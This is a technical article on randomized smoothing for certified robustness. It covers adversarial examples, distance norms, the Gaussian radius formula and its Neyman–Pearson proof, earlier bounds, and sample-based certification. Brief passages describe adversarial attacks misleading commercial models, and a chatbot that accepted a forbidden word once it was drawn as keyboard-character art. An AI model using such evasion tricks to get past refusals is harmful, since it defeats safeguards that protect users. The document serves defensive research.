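# Certified radii from randomized smoothing: the Gaussian formula, discrete inputs and mixtures over training sets

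## Small input changes, smoothed classifiers and certified radii

Randomized smoothing is a method for building classifiers whose answers provably stay the same under small changes to the input. A classifier is a program that assigns its input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "panda" or "gibbon" for a photograph, or "safe" or "unsafe" for a message. Smoothing runs an existing classifier on many randomly disturbed copies of the input and returns the class it outputs most often. When the disturbance is Gaussian noise (independent draws from a normal distribution, one added to each number in the input), a one-line formula converts how often that class appears into a distance, and no change to the input shorter than that distance can alter the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the formula and named the method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

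### Adversarial examples

Randomized smoothing addresses a weakness that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) illustrated with a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled the photograph correctly. They then raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network labelled it a gibbon.

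An input like the second picture is an adversarial example. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) writes the conditions for this as d(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x) ≠ f(x′), which mean that the inputs x and x′ are within a small distance ε of each other and the classifier f gives them different labels.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect as the sum of many small changes. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of n input numbers and the weights have average size m, an attacker can raise the score by εmn by shifting each number by ε in the direction that raises it. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so shifting each by 0.007 can change the score as much as shifting a single number of average weight by more than 1,000. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, so a classifier can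 be steady under random noise and still fail under a chosen change that is no larger.

Models still have this weakness twelve years later. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading commercial models on subtly altered images and misled them in 77.1% of cases on average. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) reached success rates of up to 97% on three such models.

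### Four distances

The definition of an adversarial example does not specify the distance d, and four choices are common. Changing the input (10, 20, 30, 40) to (13, 16, 30, 40) gives differences of 3, −4, 0 and 0.

| Distance | Rule | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | square root of the summed squares of the differences (straight-line distance) | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single difference, ignoring sign | 4 |
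| ℓ1 | sum of the differences, ignoring signs | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| ℓ0 | number of positions that differ | 2 |

The ℓ0 distance suits text because a word either changes or does not, and subtracting one word from another makes no sense. For images, researchers mostly use ℓ2 and ℓ∞, which can rank changes quite differently. Cohen and colleagues note that, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, a change of ℓ2 length 1.0 could move one pixel by all 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8. Changing each of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph by one brightness level gives an ℓ∞ distance of only 1/255, or about 0.004, but an ℓ2 distance of about 1.5.

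### Defences that have survived and defences with a proof

Most proposed defences are empirical, meaning that their designers tried the known attacks and the attacks failed. The most successful is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. In an early test on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

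A falling error rate shows only that one attack has become less effective, and the record of empirical defences, recounted in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), is poor. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues then found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference worked by obscuring the gradients (the slopes that many attacks follow), and found ways around this. Tramèr and colleagues later broke thirteen more. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, likewise describes a history of defences being tested against weak attacks and then broken by stronger ones. It still counts adversarial training among the few approaches that have held up, though it reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

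A certified defence comes with a proof that no input within a stated distance receives a different label. The most direct way to get one is to analyse the network itself. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, each of which passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If the sign of every unit's input is known, the network is a linear function and easy to check. An exact verifier first computes bounds on each unit's input. Where the bounds don't determine the sign, it splits the problem into two cases and repeats. With k undecided units there can be 2^k cases, which for k = 30 is over a billion. Good bounds rule out most of them in practice, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) point out in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential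 growth in the worst case.

Conservative verifiers skip the case-splitting, which makes their bounds looser. They either prove the property or return "unknown". Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, then adds the two. The result is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A verifier that tracks only the range of each quantity bounds y₁ and y₂ between −2 and 2, and so bounds their sum between −4 and 4. The error compounds with every layer. Sharper methods track how quantities depend on each other, but they need a lot of GPU memory.

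*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of neural network verifiers on six image networks trained specifically to be certifiable. The verifier that went on to win the competition failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each, and its failure rate on one of the networks was 14.33%. The proposers of another test shrank transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to two or three layers to make them tractable at all. One network in the competition has 138 million parameters, but it accounts for only 18 checks, some of which alter a single pixel. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the point where scaling becomes hard at a few million neurons.

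### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network. It starts from a base classifier f, about which it assumes nothing, and defines a new one, the smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + noise) = c) is largest.

The noise in each coordinate has mean zero and standard deviation σ, which the user chooses. The top-class probability, p_A, is the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy of x. If f labels 84% of all possible noisy copies "panda", 10% "gibbon" and the rest something else, then g(x) is "panda" and p_A is 0.84.

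The noise is usually much larger than the changes it protects against; Cohen and colleagues' noisy images are visibly grainy. A small shift of x moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one and the vote cannot change much. This reasoning depends only on how often f returns each class, not on how f works inside. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) says this black-box property is why the method applies to any classifier without modification.

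The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier f may be as fragile as before, so someone who certifies g but deploys f has no protection.

A certified radius is a proven lower bound on the distance from an input x to the nearest input on which g gives a different answer. Usually nobody can compute that distance itself. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method. For each distance δ, the method takes the lowest probability that the winning class could have at any input within δ of x. The radius is the largest δ at which this probability stays above a threshold, which is one half for a majority vote. The proof covers every change within the radius, including changes from attacks that nobody has yet invented. *RRISE* (2026) contrasts this with empirical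 defences, which remain open to attackers who adapt.

Radii differ from input to input, so researchers summarise them as certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Suppose g labels eight of ten test images correctly, six of those eight with a radius of at least 0.5 and three with a radius of at least 1. Its ordinary accuracy is 80%, and its certified accuracy is 60% at 0.5 and 30% at 1. Exact verifiers use the same measure with the radius fixed in advance. In the trial that Ladner and colleagues describe, one network classified 83.54% of its test images correctly, but its certified accuracy was 66.04% for ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255.

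### Φ and its inverse

Under Gaussian noise, we can turn a probability into a distance using one standard function, Φ. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z. Half of all draws fall below zero, so Φ(0) = 0.5, while Φ(1) ≈ 0.841 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.977.

The inverse, Φ⁻¹, takes a probability and returns the matching z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. The function grows without limit as the probability approaches 1, but slowly, and Φ⁻¹(0.999) is only about 3.09. Because the bell curve is symmetric, Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p).

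### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate concerns constancy, which is different from correctness. A classifier that labels every input "panda" has an infinite radius everywhere and is useless.

The chosen distance also need not match meaning. Anderson and colleagues show a stop sign with stickers on it. Its pixels differ a lot from those of a clean sign, yet any driver still reads "stop", and such stickers have fooled image classifiers. In text, "the drug is safe" and "the drug is lethal" are one word apart, so a certificate covering one-word changes would guarantee the same label for both, which a user would not want. NIST describes the opposite case, in which a chatbot refused a request containing a forbidden word but accepted it when the word was drawn as a picture out of keyboard characters. The two requests meant the same but shared hardly any characters.

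The certificate gives no information about what happens beyond the radius, where the answer may hold for some distance or flip at once. This matters because the radii tend to be small. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* notes that radii from randomized smoothing are typically too small to cover changes that people cannot see. A likely reason is that even a change of one brightness level, spread across the whole image, has an ℓ2 length of 1.5.

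### Closed form

Cohen and colleagues' radius for Gaussian noise, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), is in closed form, meaning that it is a finite expression in standard functions of the vote probabilities and noise settings and can be evaluated without a search. Φ⁻¹ is not an elementary function like the square root, but it counts as standard by convention, and every statistics package supplies it.

An invented example shows what it means for a radius to have no closed form. Suppose the winning class's worst-case probability at distance r is Φ(2 − r). The radius is the r at which this falls to one half, which is r = 2 because Φ(0) = 0.5. Now suppose the worst case is a weighted average of two such terms, 0.3·Φ(2 − r) + 0.7·Φ(1 − r). No standard formula isolates r, so a computer has to search for it numerically. The expression is about 0.60 at r = 1 and about 0.26 at r = 2, so the radius lies between them. At r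 = 1.5 it is 0.42, which is below one half, and at r = 1.25 it is 0.51, which is slightly above. Halving the interval a few more times gives r ≈ 1.29.

A radius found by numerical search is as much a guarantee as one from a formula, provided the program rounds down. The formula is faster and shows how the radius depends on its inputs. For example, doubling σ doubles the radius if p_A stays the same. Usage of the term "closed-form" varies. Delattre and colleagues call their certificate for combined text and images closed-form because a single threshold governs it, but their procedure finds the radius by numerical root finding. Under the stricter definition, which requires a formula for the radius itself, their certificate is numerical.

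A defender can also randomize without Gaussian noise, by hiding words at random or by training many models on random parts of a dataset. The second method guards against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training examples. The vote and the general method for finding a radius still apply in both cases, but there may be no formula for the radius. Whether there is one depends on the properties of the noise.

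## The Gaussian radius formula and its proof

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any base classifier f, even one whose own output is partly random. Let p_A be the top-class probability at an input x, and let p_B be the probability of the runner-up, the class that f returns second most often on noisy copies of x. Then the smoothed classifier g returns the same class at every input whose ℓ2 distance from x is less than

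R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With only two classes, p_B equals 1 − p_A, so Φ⁻¹(p_B) equals −Φ⁻¹(p_A) and the formula shrinks to

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The short form is also safe with more than two classes, because all the losing classes together have probability 1 − p_A and the runner-up cannot have more than that. It just gives a smaller radius, as these examples with σ = 0.5 show.

| p_A | p_B | Form | R |
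|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | at most 0.1 | short | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | full | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | at most 0.01 | short | 1.16 |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | full | 0.18 |

In the last row, the winning class has less than half the votes, so the short form certifies no radius. The full form still gives a small radius because the runner-up has considerably fewer votes.

Because Φ⁻¹ grows slowly, reducing the combined probability of the other classes from 10% to 1% doesn't quite double the radius. The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. This is reasonable because Gaussian noise can reach every point of the input space, so f can return one class with probability 1 only if it returns that class almost everywhere.

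Nobody can compute p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, but the theorem still holds with any lower bound in place of p_A and any upper bound in place of p_B.

### The worst classifier with a given vote

The proof is easiest with two classes, say "panda" and "gibbon". Let δ be the vector added to the input x, and let ‖δ‖ be its ℓ2 length. Let X and Y be random noisy copies of x and x + δ. Their distributions are Gaussians with the same spread, centred on x and x + δ respectively. We know that f returns "panda" on X with probability p_A, and we want to guarantee that it returns "panda" on Y with probability above one half.

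Many classifiers have the same p_A at x but can behave very differently at x + δ. Since we assume nothing else about f, the guarantee has to hold for all of them. It is enough to find the one that returns "panda" least often on Y, because if its probability of returning "panda" there is above one half, so is f's.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933, in a different setting. They considered a test that receives one sample and decides which of two known distributions, X or Y, it came from. A false alarm is the answer "Y" when the sample came from X. Among all tests with the same false-alarm rate, they looked for the one that detects Y most often. Here f is the test, "gibbon" is the answer "Y", and the false-alarm rate is 1 − p_A. The worst possible f is the test Neyman and Pearson were looking for.

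According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, that test computes the likelihood ratio for each sample z, which is how many times more probable z is if it came from the altered input than if it came from the original. The test outputs "Y" when the ratio is above a threshold chosen to give the required false-alarm rate.

An invented case with only four possible noisy samples shows why.

| Sample | Probability from x | Probability from x + δ | Likelihood ratio |
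|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

Suppose that f returns "panda" on noisy copies of x with probability 0.7. If it does so by returning "panda" on a, c and d, the panda vote at the altered input is 0.8. If it instead returns "panda" on a and b, the two samples with the lowest ratios, the vote falls to 0.3, which is the minimum for any classifier with the same 0.7 at x. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes finding this minimum as a knapsack problem, in which one packs samples in order of their ratio until their total probability under x reaches p_A.

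The general proof is an exchange argument. Let S be the set of samples whose ratio is at most t, with t chosen so that X falls in S with probability p_A. Suppose one classifier returns "panda" exactly on S. Any other classifier with the same p_A must drop some samples inside S and add samples outside S with the same total probability under X. Each unit of X-probability dropped carries at most t units of Y-probability, and each unit added carries more than t, so the exchange can only raise the panda vote on Y. The argument also covers classifiers that return "panda" on a sample only some of the time, so the theorem holds for a random f.

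### Why the worst boundary is flat

Under Gaussian noise, the probability density of a noisy copy at z is proportional to exp(−‖z − x‖²/2σ²) if it came from x, and to exp(−‖z − x − δ‖²/2σ²) if it came from x + δ. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is therefore

(‖z − x‖² − ‖z − x − δ‖²) / 2σ².

Multiplying out the second square gives ‖z − x‖² − 2δᵀ(z − x) + ‖δ‖², where δᵀ(z − x) means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The term ‖z − x‖² now occurs once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and it cancels. What remains is

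δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ².

The quadratic terms in z cancel because both Gaussians have the same σ, so the log likelihood ratio is a linear function of z. If σ differed between x and x + δ, a quadratic term would remain and the boundary would be curved.

It helps to write u for δᵀ(z − x)/‖δ‖, the distance that z lies from x in the direction of δ. In these terms the log likelihood ratio is

‖δ‖u/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ²,

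which rises steadily with u and depends on nothing else about z. For a photograph of 150,528 numbers, that leaves 150,527 independent directions at right angles to δ. The noise in those directions has no effect on the ratio at all.

Thresholding the ratio is therefore the same as thresholding u. The points with u below a fixed value form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, and this boundary is perpendicular to δ. So the worst base classifier returns "panda" in this half-space and "gibbon" outside it.

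### Solving for the radius

We still have to place the boundary. For a noisy copy of x, u follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The worst classifier returns "panda" with probability p_A, so its boundary lies at u = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For a noisy copy of x + δ, u has the same standard deviation but its mean is ‖δ‖. The probability that it falls below the boundary is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

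This is the lowest panda vote that any f with the given p_A can have at x + δ. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, it falls as follows:

| Length of the change | Lowest possible panda vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 |

Since Φ(0) = 1/2 and Φ is increasing, the vote stays above 1/2 exactly when Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > 0. This is equivalent to ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the short form of the theorem.

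Geometrically, the radius is the distance from x to the worst-case decision boundary. When the shifted input reaches that boundary, half of the Gaussian noise around it falls on each side and the vote is tied.

With more than two classes, the same lemma has to work in both directions. The winning class loses as much as it possibly can, so its vote falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). The runner-up gains as much as it can. Its worst region is a half-space on the far side of x, and its vote rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two votes are equal when

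Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ = Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ,

and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the full formula. The factor of one half appears because the gap closes from both ends. In the example with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, the tie comes at a length of 0.73, where both classes have 43% of the vote. The winner has already lost its majority by then, but no rival has overtaken it, which is where the extra radius over 0.64 comes from. The same bound covers every other losing class, since each has a probability of at most p_B.

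### How good the formula is

Cohen and colleagues' second theorem shows that their certificate is tight, so no one can enlarge it without knowing more about f than its vote probabilities. For any change δ longer than R, the half-space classifier from the proof has exactly the right p_A at x but returns "panda" on fewer than half of the noisy copies of x + δ, so its smoothed version changes its answer. Someone who has seen only p_A can't rule out that f is this classifier, and so can't certify δ. Because the argument works for δ in any direction, the certifiable changes form exactly a ball of radius R.

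For more than two classes, the construction uses both half-spaces, and f returns the remaining classes in the strip between them. The half-spaces must not overlap, which requires p_A + p_B ≤ 1. Estimated bounds can violate this condition, but replacing p_B with 1 − p_A then restores it and also enlarges the radius.

We can check the formula on a linear classifier, because its true robustness is easy to compute. With fixed weights w and bias b, it returns one class when wᵀx + b is positive and the other when it is negative. The distance from x to the decision boundary is |wᵀx + b|/‖w‖. For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), wᵀx + b is 20 and ‖w‖ is 5, so the distance is 4. With σ = 2, the boundary is two standard deviations away, so p_A is Φ(2), or about 0.977, and the formula gives 2 × 2 = 4. With σ = 4, the boundary is one standard deviation away, so p_A drops to Φ(1), or about 0.841, and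 the formula again gives 4 × 1 = 4.

For a linear classifier, the formula gives the true distance to the decision boundary at any noise level. Smoothing doesn't move the boundary, because symmetric noise centred on an input always has most of its mass on that input's side. A larger σ doesn't increase the certified radius, because the probability of the top class under the noise falls by just enough to offset it.

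For other classifiers, the formula can certify a radius far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme example on a line, with σ = 1. Let f return "gibbon" between −0.61 and 0.61 and "panda" everywhere else. At x = 0, where "gibbon" is most likely, "panda" still has probability 0.54. Moving x in either direction raises that probability, so g returns "panda" everywhere and its true radius is infinite, but the formula certifies a radius of only 0.1 at x = 0. The same construction works with any positive number in place of 0.1.

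This doesn't contradict tightness, because a half-space classifier with the same p_A of 0.54 does flip at a distance of 0.1, and we can't distinguish the two from p_A alone. Chen and colleagues call this property "black-box tight". The formula is the best possible for someone who can only count votes at x, but the actual classifier may be much more robust.

Further information about f can recover some of the missing radius. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, also measure how often f returns the winning class under a second noise distribution. For two classes, they prove that one second distribution would be enough to find the true radius if it covered exactly the region where f returns one of the classes. The vote under it would then be 0 or 1, which together with p_A determines the region. Nobody knows that region for a neural network, so they instead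 use noise confined to a ball around the input. On three image datasets, they still obtained consistently larger radii than the standard formula gives.

### A second proof, by limiting the slope

A different argument gives the same formula and shows why it contains Φ⁻¹. The argument uses p(x), the probability that f returns a given class on a noisy copy of x. As x moves, p(x) changes smoothly even if f jumps from one class to another, and the argument bounds how fast p(x) can change.

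A function is L-Lipschitz if its value never changes by more than L times the distance moved. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz for every f. The two-class radius follows from this bound. The function equals Φ⁻¹(p_A) at x and must fall to Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 for the vote to be tied. Since it falls at a rate of at most 1/σ, this takes a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more classes, the winner's curve can fall and the runner-up's can rise, each at a rate of at most 1/σ. The gap between them therefore shrinks at a rate of at most 2/σ, which again gives the factor of one half.

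Their proof takes σ = 1 and bounds the slope of p in one direction. This slope is the average, over the noise, of f's score times the component of the noise in that direction, where the score is 1 if f returns the class and 0 if not. Among all f with the same p(x), the average is highest when f returns the class exactly where that component is largest, by the same exchange argument that proved the Neyman–Pearson lemma. This region is again a half-space, and its slope is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density.

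| p | Steepest possible slope of p, with σ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 |

So the vote can change quickly when it is close to even, but only slowly when it is nearly unanimous. Applying Φ⁻¹ exactly compensates for this difference. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), and the chain rule multiplies it by the slope of the vote, giving a product of at most 1 everywhere. For a linear f, the product equals 1 at every point in the direction of the boundary, which also shows why the formula is exact for linear f.

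Bounding the slope of p directly, instead of the slope of Φ⁻¹(p), gives a much weaker certificate. Salman and colleagues give one such bound, √(2/π) or about 0.80, which can't certify a radius above 0.63σ however lopsided the vote. Their sharper calculation shows that the slope never exceeds 0.40, which raises the maximum radius to 1.25σ. Any fixed bound on the slope limits the radius because it doesn't account for how slowly p changes near 1.

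Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, proved the Lipschitz result independently. They extended Cohen and colleagues' half-space argument to functions that return any number between 0 and 1, not just a vote for or against a class. They needed this for saliency maps, which score how much each pixel contributed to a classification. Pixel scores, unlike class probabilities, don't have to add up to a fixed total. The extension let them certify that a minimum number of the highest-scoring pixels would stay among the highest after an attack.

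*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) applies the result to encoders, networks that turn an input into a list of features. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed to have a limited slope, treats smoothing as another method, one that uses averaging to impose such a limit.

The slope argument also shows that knowing more about f could give a larger certified radius. The worst case is a classifier that jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) points out that a base classifier whose scores are themselves Lipschitz cannot jump like this, so its smoothed version has a smaller maximum slope and a larger certified radius. Using this larger radius requires a proof that f is Lipschitz, which the standard formula does not need.

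### Two earlier bounds

Cohen and colleagues didn't invent smoothing with a guarantee. Two earlier papers proved smaller radii for the same smoothed classifier.

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, borrowed a tool from data protection. Differential privacy is a way of adding randomness to a calculation on a database so that changing one record hardly changes the distribution of the results. They treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. In the case of Gaussian noise on the input, the privacy guarantee is that for any class c

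P(f(X) = c) ≤ e^β · P(f(Y) = c) + γ,

and likewise with X and Y exchanged. Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that one may choose freely, and γ = 1.25·exp(−σ²β²/2‖δ‖²).

Using the inequality once for the winner and once for the runner-up limits how far the first can fall and the second can rise. The winner keeps at least (p_A − γ)/e^β, and the runner-up gets at most e^β·p_B + γ. The answer of g is therefore safe if

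p_A > e^{2β}·p_B + (1 + e^β)γ.

Solving for ‖δ‖ and choosing the β that maximizes it gives a radius. The reasoning is sound, but the radius is smaller than necessary because the privacy inequality only bounds the difference between two overlapping Gaussians instead of describing it exactly. The restriction to β ≤ 1 also limits the radius to 0.57σ, even when the vote is unanimous.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, got closer with the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, with an adjustable order α. Their proof has three steps:

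1. If two lists of class probabilities have different winners, the divergence between them is at least −log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M). Here M is a generalised average of p_A and p_B, namely (½(p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)).
2. Running both noisy clouds through f cannot increase the divergence between them.
3. The divergence between the two Gaussian clouds is exactly α‖δ‖²/2σ².

So if α‖δ‖²/2σ² is below the minimum in step 1, the winner can't have changed. One then picks the α above 1 that gives the largest radius. (Anyone who wants to program this should take the formula from the original paper. Cohen and colleagues' appendix misprints the last exponent as 1 − α.)

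Evaluating all three bounds for two classes gives the following radii, in multiples of σ.

| Bound | p_A = 0.7 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.55 | at most 0.57 |
| Li and colleagues | 0.42 | 1.03 | 1.91 | no limit |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.52 | 1.28 | 2.33 | no limit |

All three certificates are valid for the same classifier, and their radii differ only because their proofs do. The Rényi proof gives a radius about 20% too small throughout this range. It reduces the two Gaussian distributions to a single number, their divergence, and must then allow for every pair of votes compatible with that number, including pairs that no f could produce from two Gaussians. The Neyman–Pearson proof keeps the whole likelihood ratio, so its radius is tight. But it requires a tractable ratio, and a divergence is often easy to bound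 without one.

### Three properties of Gaussian noise

The derivation used three facts about the noise, and each of them did separate work.

**The likelihood ratio depends only on the projection u, which is normally distributed under both x and x + δ, however many coordinates the input has.** This reduces a problem in 150,528 dimensions to a comparison of two normal distributions on a line. Otherwise, we would have to work out the ratio's distribution in the full space. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, consider the hypothesis-testing approach accessible only for simple kinds of noise and simple attacks. They study noise over whole training sets, where the ratio is too complicated for this approach.

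**The ratio varies continuously.** With Gaussian noise, every p_A has a threshold at which the worst classifier has exactly that vote, and the threshold is a smooth function of p_A. This isn't true of the four samples in the table above. With p_A = 0.7, the worst classifier returns "panda" on a and b, but with p_A = 0.8 no threshold fits, because a and b give 0.7 and adding c gives 0.9. The worst classifier then has to return "panda" on c half of the time, and its vote at the altered input is 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45. The lemma still holds, but the answer comes from adding up samples in order and splitting the last one, rather than from solving an equation like Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ) = ½.

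**Only the length of the change matters.** A certified radius has to cover changes in every direction. Gaussian noise with the same σ in every coordinate is distributed the same way in every direction, so the lowest possible vote depends only on the length of the change, and it falls as the length grows. Calculating the radius in one direction therefore gives it for all directions. If one coordinate received less noise than the others, the lowest possible vote would fall further for a change to that coordinate than for an equally long change elsewhere, and that coordinate would determine the radius.

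## Estimating the radius from samples, and the accuracy achieved

For a neural network, the radius formula must use a lower bound on p_A, which Cohen and colleagues obtain by sampling. They run f on many noisy copies of the input, count the votes and calculate how low p_A could plausibly be given that count.

### From votes to a radius

They call the procedure CERTIFY. It has four steps:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies of x (they use 100) and pick the class that appears most often.
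2. Run f on a large number n of fresh noisy copies (they use 100,000) and count how often that class appears.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound on p_A.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs fresh copies because a class may lead a sample by luck, and its count in that sample would then overstate its probability. A wrong pick in step 1 does little harm, because a class that isn't the true winner has a probability of at most one half. Step 3 will then almost always give a bound below one half, and the procedure will abstain.

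Step 3 uses a bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. Suppose the class got k of the n votes. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p_A at which a count of k or more would have probability α, where α is a small failure probability that the user chooses. If p_A were any lower, a count that high would be even less likely. Software computes the bound as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. For example, if f returns "panda" on 99,000 of 100,000 copies and α is 0.001, the bound is 0.989 and the radius is 2.29σ. The raw share of 0.99 would give a radius of 2.33σ, but with no guarantee.

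The failure probability α is the maximum chance that CERTIFY returns a class and radius when g gives a different answer somewhere within that radius. This chance comes only from the random noise drawn in that run, and α does not limit the chance that the class is incorrect. α applies to each run separately, so certifying 10,000 images at α = 0.001 could produce up to ten false certificates on average.

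A user who only wants g's answer, without a radius, can run a faster procedure called PREDICT. It takes the two classes with the most votes and tests whether the gap between them could be due to chance. With α = 0.001 and 100 votes split between two classes, PREDICT gives an answer at 67 to 33 but abstains at 66 to 34. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image with 100 samples. PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

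An attacker can exploit these abstentions by moving an input to just inside the certified radius, where the vote may be close to even and PREDICT will often abstain. The certificate guarantees that g's answer stays the same, but not that a finite sample will determine that answer.

### The ceiling set by the number of samples

Suppose f returns "panda" on every possible input, so that the true radius is infinite. All n votes then agree. If p_A were some number p, a unanimous count would have probability pⁿ. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the p at which this equals α, which is α^(1/n). No count can do better than a unanimous one, so the radius can never exceed

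σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, α^(1/n) is about 0.99993, so the ceiling on the certified radius is about 3.8σ, however robust the model is. The table shows how this ceiling and the radius for a 99% vote depend on n.

| Samples | Radius if 99% of votes agree | Radius if all votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.35σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 1.98σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 2.21σ | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 2.29σ | 3.81σ |
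| 1,000,000 | 2.31σ | 4.35σ |

For an input with a 99% vote, more samples soon add little to the certified radius, which can't exceed 2.33σ. For a near-unanimous input, more samples keep increasing the radius, but the number needed grows rapidly. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million. Plots of certified accuracy against radius therefore fall gradually and then drop to zero at the largest radius that the number of samples can certify.

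*LipNeXt* (2026) develops a rival approach, large networks with a limited slope, which gives certificates without sampling. It objects that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes significantly more samples. The rate, α, can never reach zero, but lowering it reduces the radius only slightly for the same number of samples, because α enters the formula only through its n-th root. With 100,000 samples and α at one in a million, the largest certifiable radius is still 3.64σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy hardly depends on α. *LipNeXt* also objects that smoothing takes thousands of runs of the network per image, which is harder to answer.

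### Training the base classifier on noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but a classifier that can't recognise noisy images gets no useful radius. An ordinary network wasn't trained on such images. For a photograph stored as 150,528 numbers and σ = 0.5, the noise vector has a typical ℓ2 length of about 194, so almost every noisy copy lies far from anything in the training data.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports how training on noisy images affects certified accuracy at σ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, smoothing a network trained only on clean images gave a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius 0, which is worse than guessing. Training on noisy images raised this to 63.4%. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy from 0.4% to 56.5%.

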